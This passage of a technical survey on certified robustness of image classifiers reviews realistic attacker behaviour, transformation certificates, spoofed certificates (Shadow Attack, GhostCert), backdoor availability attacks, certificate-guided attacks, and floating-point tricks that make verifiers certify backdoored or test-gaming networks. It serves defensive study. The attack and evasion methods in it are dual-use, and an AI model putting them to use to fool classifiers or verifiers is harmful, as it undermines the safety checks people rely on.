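This would matter little if real attackers had to keep their changes tiny. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers faced that restriction, and by July 2018 they hadn't found a compelling one. Attackers did face restrictions, but of other kinds:

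- Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep it watchable. Viewers will put up with cropping, a large border or footage filmed from a television screen.
- A spammer has to deliver an advertisement, but can design the image from scratch. There is no original photograph from which to measure a distance.
- A banned visitor trying to get past a face-recognition camera has to look unsuspicious to the guards. Any convincing disguise will do.

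The stop sign is a poor example of a small-change attack, because an attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss the sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Either method works in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Designers of these cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best MNIST defence of the time, an adversarially trained network that nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ limit. When they changed only the background around each digit, with no limit on the size of the change, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In another test, they drew a straight line across the image at a random angle. They needed a median of six attempts to find an error this way, and no access to the network.

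### Later evidence about real attackers

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues examined the logs of a commercial detector that uses image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages and passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through about half of these pages until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

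The attackers used simple tricks. They altered the style of the company's name in 25 of the pages, blurred the logo in 23, cropped part of the image in 20, and left out the company's name altogether in 16. Phishers have used similar methods against text-recognition software for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't be certain that no attacker used gradients, because they can't tell from an image how someone made it. Their sample also contains only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it would have missed any more sophisticated attack that made the detector confidently accept a page. The study is good evidence that crude attacks work and that attackers use them, but weaker evidence that refined attacks are absent.

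Research on other systems suggests the same. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, repeats the observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such software. It adds that outsiders normally can't see the model's gradients or send it test queries. The evidence in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) is more mixed. Its survey of 271 industry practitioners found that every type of attack it considered could apply to systems in use, although researchers often assume an attacker with more access than is realistic.

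The size of a visible change is also a poor guide to whether people will notice it. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), 470 people judged whether screenshots showed genuine or phishing pages. They tended to overlook a new background image but noticed typing errors, even though the new background changes much more of the page and so would be larger when measured by a norm.

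Even a certificate for the right kind of change covers only the classifier. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the models that judge a post's content at Facebook are the last of four layers, after checks for automated activity, fake accounts and unusual behaviour. They also describe an attack on the software that prepares images for classification. That software turns the attacker's image into a different picture, and the classifier correctly labels that picture instead of the original.

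### Certificates for rotation and lighting

In response, researchers can define a more realistic perturbation set and prove robustness over that. Li, Weber and colleagues (2020) do this for several common image changes in *TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing).

Brightness is the easiest case because brightness shifts add up just as pixel noise does. Brightening an image by a and then by b is the same as brightening it once by a + b. TSS therefore classifies many copies of the image with random brightness shifts and takes a vote. The smoothing theorem still applies, but the radius is now an amount of brightness. With a standard deviation of 0.4, a certificate for shifts of up to 0.4 in either direction needs a little over 84% of the votes. This radius doesn't depend on the number of pixels, so the certificate can cover a change with an ℓ2 size of 155.

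Rotation is harder, because a computer has to estimate new pixel values whenever it turns an image. Turning a photograph by 15 degrees twice gives a slightly different result from turning it by 30 degrees once. TSS therefore returns to ordinary pixel noise and certifies the range of angles one interval at a time.

1. It rotates the image to many closely spaced angles between −30 and +30 degrees.
2. It runs ordinary randomised smoothing on each rotated copy. Every copy must get the same class, and each gets an ℓ2 radius.
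3. It calculates an upper limit, M, on the ℓ2 distance from any rotation in the range to the nearest of these copies.
4. If M is smaller than the smallest radius, every possible rotation falls within the certified region of some copy, and the whole range is certified.

Calculating M takes care because there are infinitely many angles between two neighbouring copies. TSS measures the distance at a finer set of angles, then uses a Lipschitz constant to bound how much the distance could rise between them. The finer angles need no extra runs of the network. The procedure also stops sampling a copy as soon as its radius is clearly larger than M, and ends the attempt to certify the image if any copy fails. Even so, certifying one ImageNet image usually took between 200 and 2,000 seconds.

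The table shows results for 500 ImageNet photographs. The undefended network classified 74.4% of them correctly before any change. The last two columns give the percentage accuracy under the stronger of two attacks designed to defeat the defence.

| Permitted change | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | TSS under attack | Undefended under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0 | 72.2 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
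| Blur, standard deviation up to 6 pixels | 51.6 | 59.2 | 52.6 | 8.2 |
| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 50.0 | 72.6 | 69.2 | 46.2 |
| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4 | 46.2 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Change of scale, ±30% | 26.4 | 50.8 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

The case for TSS is strong for changes in brightness. It lowers clean accuracy by 2.2 percentage points but raises accuracy under attack by 52, so it gives more right answers overall if attackers alter more than about 4% of inputs. For rotation, it lowers clean accuracy by 28.2 points and raises accuracy under attack by 0.8, or four photographs out of 500. Attackers would have to alter about 97% of inputs before it gave more right answers overall. For changes of scale, the undefended network did better even under attack. The main benefit of TSS for rotation and scale is the proof itself, which it provides for about three photographs in ten.

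The certificates for brightness, shifts and rotation also cover less than their names suggest. The brightness model adds a constant to every pixel. Brightening a pixel by 0.4 takes it from 0.8 to 1.2, but a camera or an image file would cut it off at 1.0, and the proof doesn't include that step. The certificate for shifts assumes that the software fills the exposed edge with a mirror image of the picture. The certificate for rotation covers turning the image flat, like a print on a table, but not the change in view from walking around a stop sign.

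TSS can certify against several changes at once, but with lower certified accuracy. It was 26.6% for rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with brightness shifts of up to 20% and an additional ℓ2 change of up to 0.05. TSS also helped somewhat against changes its certificates don't cover. On ImageNet photographs with heavy artificial fog, snow and similar damage, a TSS model got 21.9% right, compared with 18.3% for the undefended network and 25.7% for AugMix, a training method that offers no certificate.

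A certificate can cover more than tiny changes to pixels, but someone has to define each kind of change mathematically in advance. An attacker can look for a kind that nobody has defined.

### When the answer ought to change

Enlarging the perturbation set can bring in images of another class. A proof that the classifier's answer never changes across the set then also proves that it misclassifies some images in the set.

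Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with MNIST, whose digits consist almost entirely of black pixels (0) and white pixels (1). A classifier could first turn every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. An ℓ∞ change of 0.4 can raise a black pixel only to 0.4 and lower a white one only to 0.6, so this first step undoes the change. On a purely black and white digit, the classifier is therefore certifiably robust at radius 0.4, whatever network follows. But an attacker can take a 1 and add the remaining strokes of a 4 in grey, so that a person sees a 4 while the network still receives the original 1.

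In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether this happens with a real network that had a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4.

The researchers altered digits in two ways. Their program took a test digit, searched the training set for a digit of a different class, and rotated, moved, stretched or slanted that digit to match the first as closely as possible. It then moved each pixel of the original towards the matching digit, by no more than the limit. The program produced 100 altered digits at each limit without using the network under attack. One of the researchers also altered 50 randomly chosen digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

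Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. They hardly ever disagreed on the unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers chose the same new digit.

| Method | ℓ∞ limit | Share of digits that changed class for people |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| Automatic | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 | 88% |

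On the 100 digits altered automatically within the certified limit of 0.4, the certified network returned the original label 96% of the time, much as its proof guaranteed. Its labels matched the human labellers' on only about 60% of these digits (the paper's introduction gives 60% and its results section 63%). On the digits altered by hand, also within the limit, they matched on 12%, about as often as guessing among ten digits would. The proof was correct, but the 87% figure describes robust accuracy only if the original label remains right throughout the perturbation set, and people thought it was wrong for most of the hand-altered digits.

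Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem. MNIST contains centred, tidy digits and few or no faint in-between ones, so a network can rely on features that work only for tidy digits. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which in MNIST is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8. A change of 0.4 can't affect this count much, but the count has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. A network that uses such clues can score well on both clean and certified accuracy.

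Training for robustness also seemed to make networks more likely to miss real changes of class. The researchers tested several networks on the altered digits that people now read as a different digit. With changes limited to 0.4, an undefended network agreed with the new human label on 51% of them, while Binary-ABS, a defended model without a certificate, agreed on 8%. At 0.3 the figures were 33% and 0%. These sets of digits were small, but in a separate series of networks, those that had learned to resist larger changes also agreed with people less often. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data improved agreement, but not to the level of the undefended network.

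### Why no simple distance fits

One remedy would be a distance measure that counts a change as small only if people would keep the same label. Tramèr and colleagues call a measure aligned with human judgement if, for any image x, every image of the same class is closer to x than any image of another class. They prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself.

Someone with such a distance could build a perfect classifier by keeping one example of each class and giving any new image the label of its nearest example. By definition, that example would belong to the right class. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier could construct such a distance by setting it to 0 when the classifier puts two images in the same class and 1 when it doesn't.

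For any distance that isn't aligned, some image has a harmless change that is larger than a change that alters its class. A radius that includes the harmless change also includes the change of class, and with a smaller radius the classifier can still fail on the harmless change. In the paper's ImageNet example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes an ℓ2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible.

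This argument rules out a distance that is right about every image, but it doesn't show that small radii are unsafe. If the radius is smaller than any change that would alter the human label, the certificate covers no images of another class, and its only fault is that it excludes many harmless changes.

Most certificates for photographs are in that position. A radius of 3.0 is far below 19, whereas an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4 on MNIST lets an attacker change every pixel by 102 levels out of 255. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved robustness to changes that large. They expect the same trade-off on harder tasks once researchers can train strongly robust models for them. The hand-altered digits also represent a determined attacker rather than a typical change, so the 12% is close to a worst-case figure.

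There were already signs in 2020 that the margin on photographs was limited. The paper cites work in which an ℓ∞ change of 16 levels made a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class, and another study in which changes of 25 levels reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. Small objects are especially vulnerable because an attacker can cover one with a small ℓ2 change.

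*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found the same effect on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 8 levels. The researchers examined 2,629 attacked images that the best adversarially trained network had misclassified. With the help of human labellers and GPT-4, they judged 727 (28%) to be invalid as tests, because the attack had either made the original object unrecognisable or added something that looked like a different class. People averaged about 90% accuracy in this study, close to the maximum its formulas predict for networks, however much computing power is used to train them.

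That network had no certificates, and certified methods still reach only modest accuracy at a radius of 8 levels. But if they improve, a certified accuracy near 100% at that radius would not be a success, because the network would provably keep the original label on some images that people no longer label that way.

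## Can an attacker get a wrong answer certified?

A certificate covers only inputs close to the one the classifier receives. If an attacker has already changed that input, the original may lie far outside the certified region. An attacker who moves an image deep enough into a wrong class can therefore obtain a wrong answer with a valid certificate, which researchers call a spoofed certificate.

### A one-number example

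Suppose the input is a single number. The classifier answers "cat" below 0 and "dog" above 0, but people see a cat everywhere below 4. With σ = 0.5 and exact vote shares, randomised smoothing gives these certificates.

| Input | People see | Answer | Votes for that answer | Certified radius | Range covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | cat | cat | 97.7% | 1.0 | −2 to 0 |
| 0.2 | cat | dog | 65.5% | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
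| 1.5 | cat | dog | 99.87% | 1.5 | 0 to 3 |

The original input is −1. An ordinary attack stops soon after the answer changes, perhaps at 0.2, where the small radius might make a careful developer suspicious. If the attacker continues to 1.5, the wrong answer gets a larger radius than the right answer had. All three certificates are true. The last one proves that every input between 0 and 3 gets the answer "dog", but that range doesn't include the original input.

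Spoofing requires a minimum change to the input. Two certified regions with different answers can't overlap, because an input in both would have two answers. If the original input has a certified radius R and the altered input has a certified radius R′, the attacker must have changed the input by at least R + R′. In the example this is 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5, which is the distance from −1 to 1.5. If a developer accepts only answers with a radius of at least 1, an attacker must change the input by at least R + 1. This gives little protection for photographs, where much larger changes can be hard to see.

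### The first spoofed certificates

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, were the first to attack the certificate as well as the classification. Their Shadow Attack penalises changes people tend to notice, such as abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, a shift in the overall colour, and unequal changes to the red, green and blue values. It sets no fixed limit on the size of the change. The result is a smooth lightening or darkening that can look natural despite a large ℓ2 length. To get the wrong answer certified, the attack looks for a change that makes the wrong class win on a large batch of noisy copies of the image.

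The attack made smoothed classifiers give a wrong answer for every test image where they had not abstained. The table compares the average certified radii of the unaltered and altered images.

| σ | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, altered | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 | – | – |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
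| 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong answers had larger radii than the right ones at every noise level. The paper makes the same claim for ImageNet, but its figures support it only at σ = 0.25, and barely. The researchers tried only ten target classes on ImageNet to save computing time, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

Training the smoothed classifier on adversarial examples, as Salman and colleagues did, did not solve the problem. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, it raised the average certified radius of unaltered images to 0.60, but the average for altered images was still higher, at 0.65.

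Spoofing doesn't depend on sampling errors either. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, which provides deterministic certificates by bounding the network's scores. At an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, about 33% of the altered images got a wrong answer with a certificate, while only 28% to 29% of unaltered images got a right answer with one. For the smaller limit of 2/255, the paper's text gives a success rate of roughly 15%, but its table implies nearly half.

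### GhostCert

The Shadow Attack made large changes to images. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025) asked whether smaller changes would work. Their attack, GhostCert, changes only the parts of a photograph that matter most to the classifier's decision. The changes follow the natural outlines of objects, and their ℓ2 length stays within a fixed limit, set between 2 and 10.

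They tested it on ImageNet against three defences, all based on randomised smoothing. The first used a single ResNet-50, a standard image network, and the second averaged the scores of three such networks. The third was DensePure, the diffusion-based method with the highest certified accuracies in the earlier comparison. For each setting they chose 100 photographs that the classifier labelled correctly.

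Against the three-network ensemble at σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded on nearly 100% of the photographs and the Shadow Attack on about 40%. When the attacker had to obtain one particular wrong class, GhostCert succeeded on over 80% and the Shadow Attack on just over 20%. These targeted results are better evidence of spoofing, because a targeted attack succeeds only if the target class receives a certificate. By the definition in the paper's appendix, an untargeted attack succeeds whenever the original class is not certified, which may include abstentions.

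One photograph had a certified radius of 0.40 before any attack. A GhostCert change of length 4 produced a wrong answer with a certified radius of 1.23. The Shadow Attack needed a change of length 13.28 on the same photograph and reached a radius of 1.14.

The radius of 1.23 is probably the largest the test settings allowed. Vo and colleagues used 1,000 samples with α = 0.001, which limits the radius to 2.46σ, or 1.23 at σ = 0.5. So every noisy copy of the altered photograph probably received the same wrong label, and the certified radius might have been larger with more samples.

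More noise made spoofing harder. In a test on 20 photographs, with the ensemble at σ = 0.5, targeted attacks never succeeded at length 2 and succeeded on 30% of photographs at length 10. At σ = 1.0, the ensemble's spoofed radii were smaller than those of the original photographs.

GhostCert concentrates its changes in part of the photograph, so a change of length 4, which would be tiny if spread evenly, may be easier to see. To test this, Vo and colleagues showed pairs of altered photographs to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked which looked more natural. The workers preferred GhostCert's version to the Shadow Attack's 74% of the time at length 2 and 62% at length 10.

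That study had only about 50 valid participants and ten pairs at each length, one of which was an attention check. More importantly, it compared the two attacks only with each other, not with the original photograph. It shows that GhostCert's changes are less noticeable than the Shadow Attack's, but it doesn't support the paper's claim that they are imperceptible.

### Forced abstention

An attack that fails to earn a certificate can still do damage by making the classifier abstain. In the one-number example, this happens when an input is very close to 0, because the vote is almost even. Vo and colleagues found that it happened often when they aimed at a particular class but allowed too small a change to reach it. Against the single network at σ = 0.5, GhostCert changes of length 2 caused abstentions on 84% of the photographs, compared with 8% for a version of the Shadow Attack with the same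 limit. At noise levels of σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.0, GhostCert's figure was only 8%.

A system that acts only on certified answers needs a fallback, such as a human reviewer or a slower program. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) studies attackers who try to overload this fallback. The attacker tampers with training so that a secret pattern in the input prevents the certifier from proving robustness. Poisoning 1% of the training data reduced the share of certifiable inputs by up to 95 percentage points.

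The attack would not show up in ordinary testing, because the test images don't contain the pattern. The developer could measure a high certified accuracy before release and then find that most inputs after release had no certificate. GhostCert doesn't require access to training, but it puts a similar burden on the fallback. If reviewers can handle 5% of a system's inputs, an attacker who raises the share without certificates to 50% leaves 90% of those inputs waiting. A car's obstacle detector may not have time for a fallback.

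Attackers can also gain just by reducing the radius. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) points out that a defender who needs a certain radius then has to use more computing time to draw extra samples.

Lorenz and colleagues attacked certifiers based on bound propagation, so smoothing is not the only method at risk. They stress that no attacker can break the guarantee of a sound certifier. An attacker can, however, make the guarantee unavailable when the user needs it.

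### Replies on behalf of certificates

Ghiasi et al. and Vo et al. both state that their attacks leave the certificates true. GhostCert's change had length 4, ten times the original photograph's certified radius of 0.40, so the original certificate did not cover it. The mathematics therefore holds, but the user sees the altered photograph with its radius of 1.23 and cannot know that the original's radius was 0.40. The larger radius gives no reason to trust the answer more, because a certificate proves that an answer is constant within the radius, not that it is correct.

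Another reply is that the attacker had unrealistic advantages. Vo and colleagues assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the network, its weights and the noise level. Most outsiders lack this knowledge, and the attackers in the previous section's phishing study used much cruder tricks. The reply is weaker for defences built from public components. Carlini and colleagues' diffusion-based classifier, for example, used only pretrained models, so an attacker who learned which ones could rebuild much of it.

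Vo and colleagues conclude that diffusion-based smoothing remains the most effective of the three defences they tested. DensePure, which uses this approach, may make spoofing harder, but it doesn't prevent it. At σ = 0.25, GhostCert's success rate against DensePure ranged from about 30% to 100%, depending on how much the attack could change the input. The Shadow Attack's ranged from 30% to 65%.

### Certificates as a guide for attackers

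An attacker can also use certificates to find smaller changes to an input that still cause a wrong answer. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that does this. A certificate proves that there are no adversarial examples within its radius, so the attacker can skip that region. Once the attacker has found a wrong answer, the certificate there shows how far the input can move back towards the original without losing that answer.

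In the one-number example, the certificate at −1 rules out every input up to 0. The certificate at 1.5 shows that the attacker can move back almost to 0 and still get "dog". The total change falls from 2.5 to just over 1, but the certified radius of the wrong answer shrinks to almost 0. This attacker wants the change to be hard to detect, whereas a spoofer wants the certificate to be large.

Cullen, Liu and colleagues report that their attack found the smallest change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. The table compares their attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that follows the gradient in many small steps, on smoothed classifiers with σ = 0.5.

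| Dataset | Success, with certificates | Success, PGD | Median ℓ2 change, with certificates | Median ℓ2 change, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 |

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 comparisons are fair, because the success rates are almost equal. On ImageNet, the new attack failed more often, and the medians count only successful attacks, so some of the apparent improvement may come from leaving out photographs that are hard to attack. The new attack was still much faster, with a median of 4.5 seconds per ImageNet photograph compared with 51 for PGD.

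The attack also did better than PGD against an MNIST network certified with interval bounds rather than smoothing. *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models* (2023) reports a similar benefit against networks that label every pixel of an image, because certified radii show which pixels are easiest to attack. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (2023) uses the smoothing proof for attack, to guarantee a consistently wrong answer over a whole distribution of altered inputs.

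Developers can use the same tools to check how far their certificates understate the true radius. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the median successful change was 56% longer than the certified radius. So for about half of the successfully attacked images, the true radius is at most about 1.6 times the certified one.

### Should certificates be confidential?

Cullen, Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should treat certificates as highly confidential. Hiding only the radius would not be enough, because anyone who knows the vote shares and σ can calculate it. For example, a service that reports 97.7% of the votes for "cat" and is known to use σ = 0.5 reveals a radius of 1.0. Keeping σ secret helps only partly, since in some of their tests the attack still outperformed other attacks when the attacker overestimated σ by 50%. They therefore recommend releasing only the predicted class.

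They did not test how much protection this gives. They expect that a determined attacker could train a substitute model and attack that instead, though this would take more effort. Secrecy offers no protection when attackers have the weights, because they can then run CERTIFY themselves. Abstaining also reveals that the vote was close, even if the service publishes no numbers.

The loss of transparency is easier to see. A hospital that receives only a label can't tell a radius of 0.1 from one of 1.2, so it can't use the radius to decide which scans to send for a second opinion. Outside researchers can't check whether the certificates are right, and a proof is valuable in large part because others can check it.

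In the position paper cited earlier, Cullen, Montague and colleagues propose showing certificates only to people with trusted access, but they also call for open and auditable code. The two demands are compatible if the developer publishes the method, the noise level, the number of samples and the certified accuracy on a labelled test set. Auditors could then rerun the whole procedure, while anonymous users would not receive the radii of their own inputs. For a closed service, this is a sensible precaution with modest drawbacks.

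Secrecy should not count as evidence that the model is secure. The guarantee inside the certified radius holds even against an attacker who knows everything, and secrecy only makes it harder to find adversarial examples outside that radius.

### The wrong settings for practical attacks

Some attacks need only the predicted class. In *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) tested three of them on 200 ImageNet photographs, with up to 2,000 queries for each. The attacks had to change the photographs by at least 30 times the certified radii, so they were much harder in practice than the certificates guaranteed.

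Maho and colleagues also found that the settings needed for large certificates are often the wrong ones for stopping such attacks. A large certificate requires many samples and a lot of noise. Against all three attacks, smoothing worked better with fewer samples, and adding more noise reduced accuracy without making the classifier much harder to attack. A network trained on noisy images, with σ = 0.25, had larger certificates than an ordinary network smoothed with σ = 0.15, but was no more robust in practice. Against one attack, it did worse than the ordinary network without smoothing.

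Using fewer samples makes these attacks harder because they search for the point at which the answer changes. In the one-number example, the smoothed classifier's true answer at 0.1 is "dog", with 58% of the votes. A majority vote over 11 noisy copies would return "cat" about 29% of the time, which can send the search in the wrong direction. With 1,001 copies, the vote would almost never return "cat". The extra samples needed for a certificate therefore also help the attacker locate the boundary more accurately.

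So a developer who chose the settings by certified radius alone could end up with a less accurate classifier that is also easier to attack in practice. But the advantage of using few samples may not last, because none of the three attacks was designed for a classifier whose answers vary at random. Athalye and colleagues defeated an earlier randomised defence by averaging over its random choices. An attacker who can repeat each query could try the same here, but would need many more queries.

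## Does the proof hold for the program that runs?

The spoofed certificates in the previous section were all true. A certificate can also be false, meaning that some input inside the certified radius changes the answer. Randomised smoothing permits a small rate of false certificates, but rounding errors and programming mistakes can push the rate higher. These errors can also produce false certificates in deterministic methods.

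The proofs in the earlier sections treat every number as exact, but computers keep a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation. Murray explains that rounding can change both the scores that the network computes and the radius that the certifier computes.

### Why the order of additions matters

Most software stores numbers in floating point, as a fixed number of significant binary digits scaled by a power of two. The common 64-bit format keeps 53 digits, so just above 2⁵³, or about nine quadrillion, it can represent only even numbers. A program that computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right, with the usual rounding rule, therefore gets 0 instead of the exact value, 1.

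- A computer that works from left to right first needs 2⁵³ + 1, which it can't store. Under the usual rule it rounds this to 2⁵³, and the final answer is 0.
- A computer that does the subtraction first gets 0, then adds 1, and the answer is 1.
- A computer that works from left to right but always rounds up gets 2⁵³ + 2 in the first step, and the answer is 2.

In the 32-bit format, which many neural networks use, the same thing happens at 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

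Each layer of a network adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and the developer rarely chooses the order. Graphics processors divide long sums among many small units, and different chips and software libraries divide them differently. The resulting rounding errors are usually tiny, but they matter if an input is so close to the edge of a class that they change the answer, or if someone has designed the network to magnify them.

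### From crafted networks to ordinary ones

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used rounding errors to build networks whose real robustness differed from the robustness a complete verifier computed. The networks contained backdoors that let a trigger input change the answer where the verifier had declared the network robust.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, altered the images rather than the networks. They trained two small networks to withstand attacks, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, then checked both with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses mixed-integer programming.

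1. They took an image that the verifier had declared robust and darkened it until it was only just robust.
2. They asked the verifier which permitted change brought the network closest to a wrong answer.
3. They added random changes of up to one five-millionth of the pixel range until the running network gave a wrong answer.

They tried this on 32 images from each dataset, with five routines for computing the network's convolutions. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. One routine, which rearranges the arithmetic to save time and makes larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 25 of the 32 images with this routine and on six with another routine for the same graphics processor. The weights were identical, so the difference came from the software alone.

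CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, so this attack had no certificates to refute. CROWN's loose bounds acted as a safety margin. But the margin wasn't enough once Jia and Rinard could also choose the network's weights and architecture, and they then got false certificates from CROWN too.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, describe an attack that needs neither crafted networks nor altered starting images. It moves an input towards the boundary by almost exactly the certified radius, then tries many neighbouring floating-point values in case one crosses the boundary. They counted successes in two settings. The weaker one only requires the length of the change to be within the radius when computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which also rounds, so the true length may be slightly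 too large. The stricter one requires an upper limit on the true length to be within the radius.

| Target | False certificates, weaker setting | False certificates, stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | over 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits, highest rate among 45 | 23.2% | 0.16% |
| MNIST network, mixed-integer verifier | 15.8% | not tested |
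| Tiny MNIST network, β-CROWN | 2.6% | not tested |

All of these figures should be zero. The large drop between the columns suggests that many successes in the weaker setting came from measuring the change inaccurately, and the 15.8% might shrink in the same way. For the two networks, Jin and colleagues also chose the radius to suit the attack, by first finding an adversarial example and then running the verifier with the radius set to its distance. A developer who picks a round number such as 0.5 would rarely choose a radius so exactly on the boundary.

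Such errors do little practical harm. For one MNIST digit, the computed radius was wrong only in the 13th decimal place. An attacker who can change the input by the full radius can almost certainly change it by a trillionth more, which the certificate never covered. The results refute the claim that no adversarial example exists within the stated radius, but they don't show that the radius is badly wrong for an ordinary model.

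### A smoothing certificate that was badly wrong

Rounding can also produce a large error. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) constructs a base classifier that takes a single number x, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and returns 1 if the result equals x and 0 otherwise. With exact arithmetic, the classifier would always return 1.

When run on a computer with σ = 0.5, the base classifier returned 1 for essentially all noisy copies of 210/255, and the standard method certified a radius of 1.26 around that point. The point 0 is 0.82 away, inside that radius, but the base classifier returned 1 for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0, so the smoothed classifier returns 0 there.

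Arithmetic with three significant digits shows what went wrong. Suppose the certified point is 0.824. Adding noise of −0.801 gives 0.023, and adding −0.800 gives 0.024. No three-digit noise value lies between these two, so a noisy copy of 0.824 can never be 0.0231, though a noisy copy of 0 can, because the noise itself can be 0.0231. The classifier can therefore use the last digits of a noisy number to test whether it could have come from 0.824. For 0.0231, it computes 0.0231 − 0.824 = −0.8009, rounds this to −0.801, adds 0.824 and gets 0.023 instead of 0.0231.

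The smoothing proof depends on the overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby inputs. Rounding may leave a large overlap for a single number, but an image has thousands of numbers, and their chances of overlap multiply. Voráček and Hein consider two CIFAR-10 images that differ by at most two levels per value. If rounding leaves a 99% chance of overlap at each of 1,536 positions, the chance that a noisy copy of one image could also be a noisy copy of the other is 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about two in ten million. Without an assumption about the base classifier, 100,000 votes on noisy copies of the first image then give almost no information about the second.

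Voráček and Hein used this to construct a classifier that memorises 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with the ten classes merged into two. Standard smoothing certifies all 1,000 at a radius of 3, yet each has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could attach such a classifier to an ordinary network and let it take over only near the test images. An inspector who used a known test set would then see excellent certificates. They compare this to the diesel scandal, in which carmakers' software recognised laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them.

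They found no comparable problem in networks that weren't designed to exploit rounding errors. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the certified accuracies of standard smoothing and a version that accounts for rounding differed by at most 0.4 percentage points at every radius and noise level they reported.

### The same network on a different machine

An attacker can also make a network behave differently depending on where it runs. Murray describes earlier research on backdoors triggered by the computing environment, such as the order of additions or the precision of the arithmetic, rather than by an input.

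Suppose part of a network computes the sum from the start of this section, t = 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, in 32-bit arithmetic. The rest of the network works properly when t is 1 and returns a wrong class when t is 0. In exact arithmetic t is always 1, so a sound verifier can prove that the mathematical network is robust. The deployed network is also robust on a machine that does the subtraction first, but it gives wrong answers on a machine that works from left to right, because t is then 0.

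The verifier's proof is correct for the mathematical network, and tighter bounds would not help. Testing could also miss the backdoor if the developer's test machine and the customer's machine add numbers in different orders. For verifiers that do account for rounding, Jia and Rinard recommend documenting exactly which implementations the proofs cover. Otherwise, the proof could stop applying after a software update or a change of graphics card without anyone noticing.

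### Accident and sabotage

Murray's 2026 experiments give the clearest evidence of when rounding matters in practice. They start from the certifier in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025), which avoids rounding by calculating with exact fractions. A computer had checked the proof that the certifier is sound. It certifies an input if the top class leads every rival by more than a Lipschitz constant times the radius. Its only remaining weakness related to rounding was the assumption that the network itself computes exactly.

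Lipschitz bounds usually understate robustness, so this slack might have been enough to absorb the network's rounding errors. Murray first searched for any false certificates and stopped after finding 30 for each of three naturally trained networks. These certificates had radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter. When the same networks ran in 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared at radii of up to about 0.009.

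Murray then asked, as a user would, whether any ordinary test image certified at the standard radius has a counterexample. Murray searched only images with whole-number pixel values, as in a normal image file. In a final test, Murray played an adversary who controls the weights.

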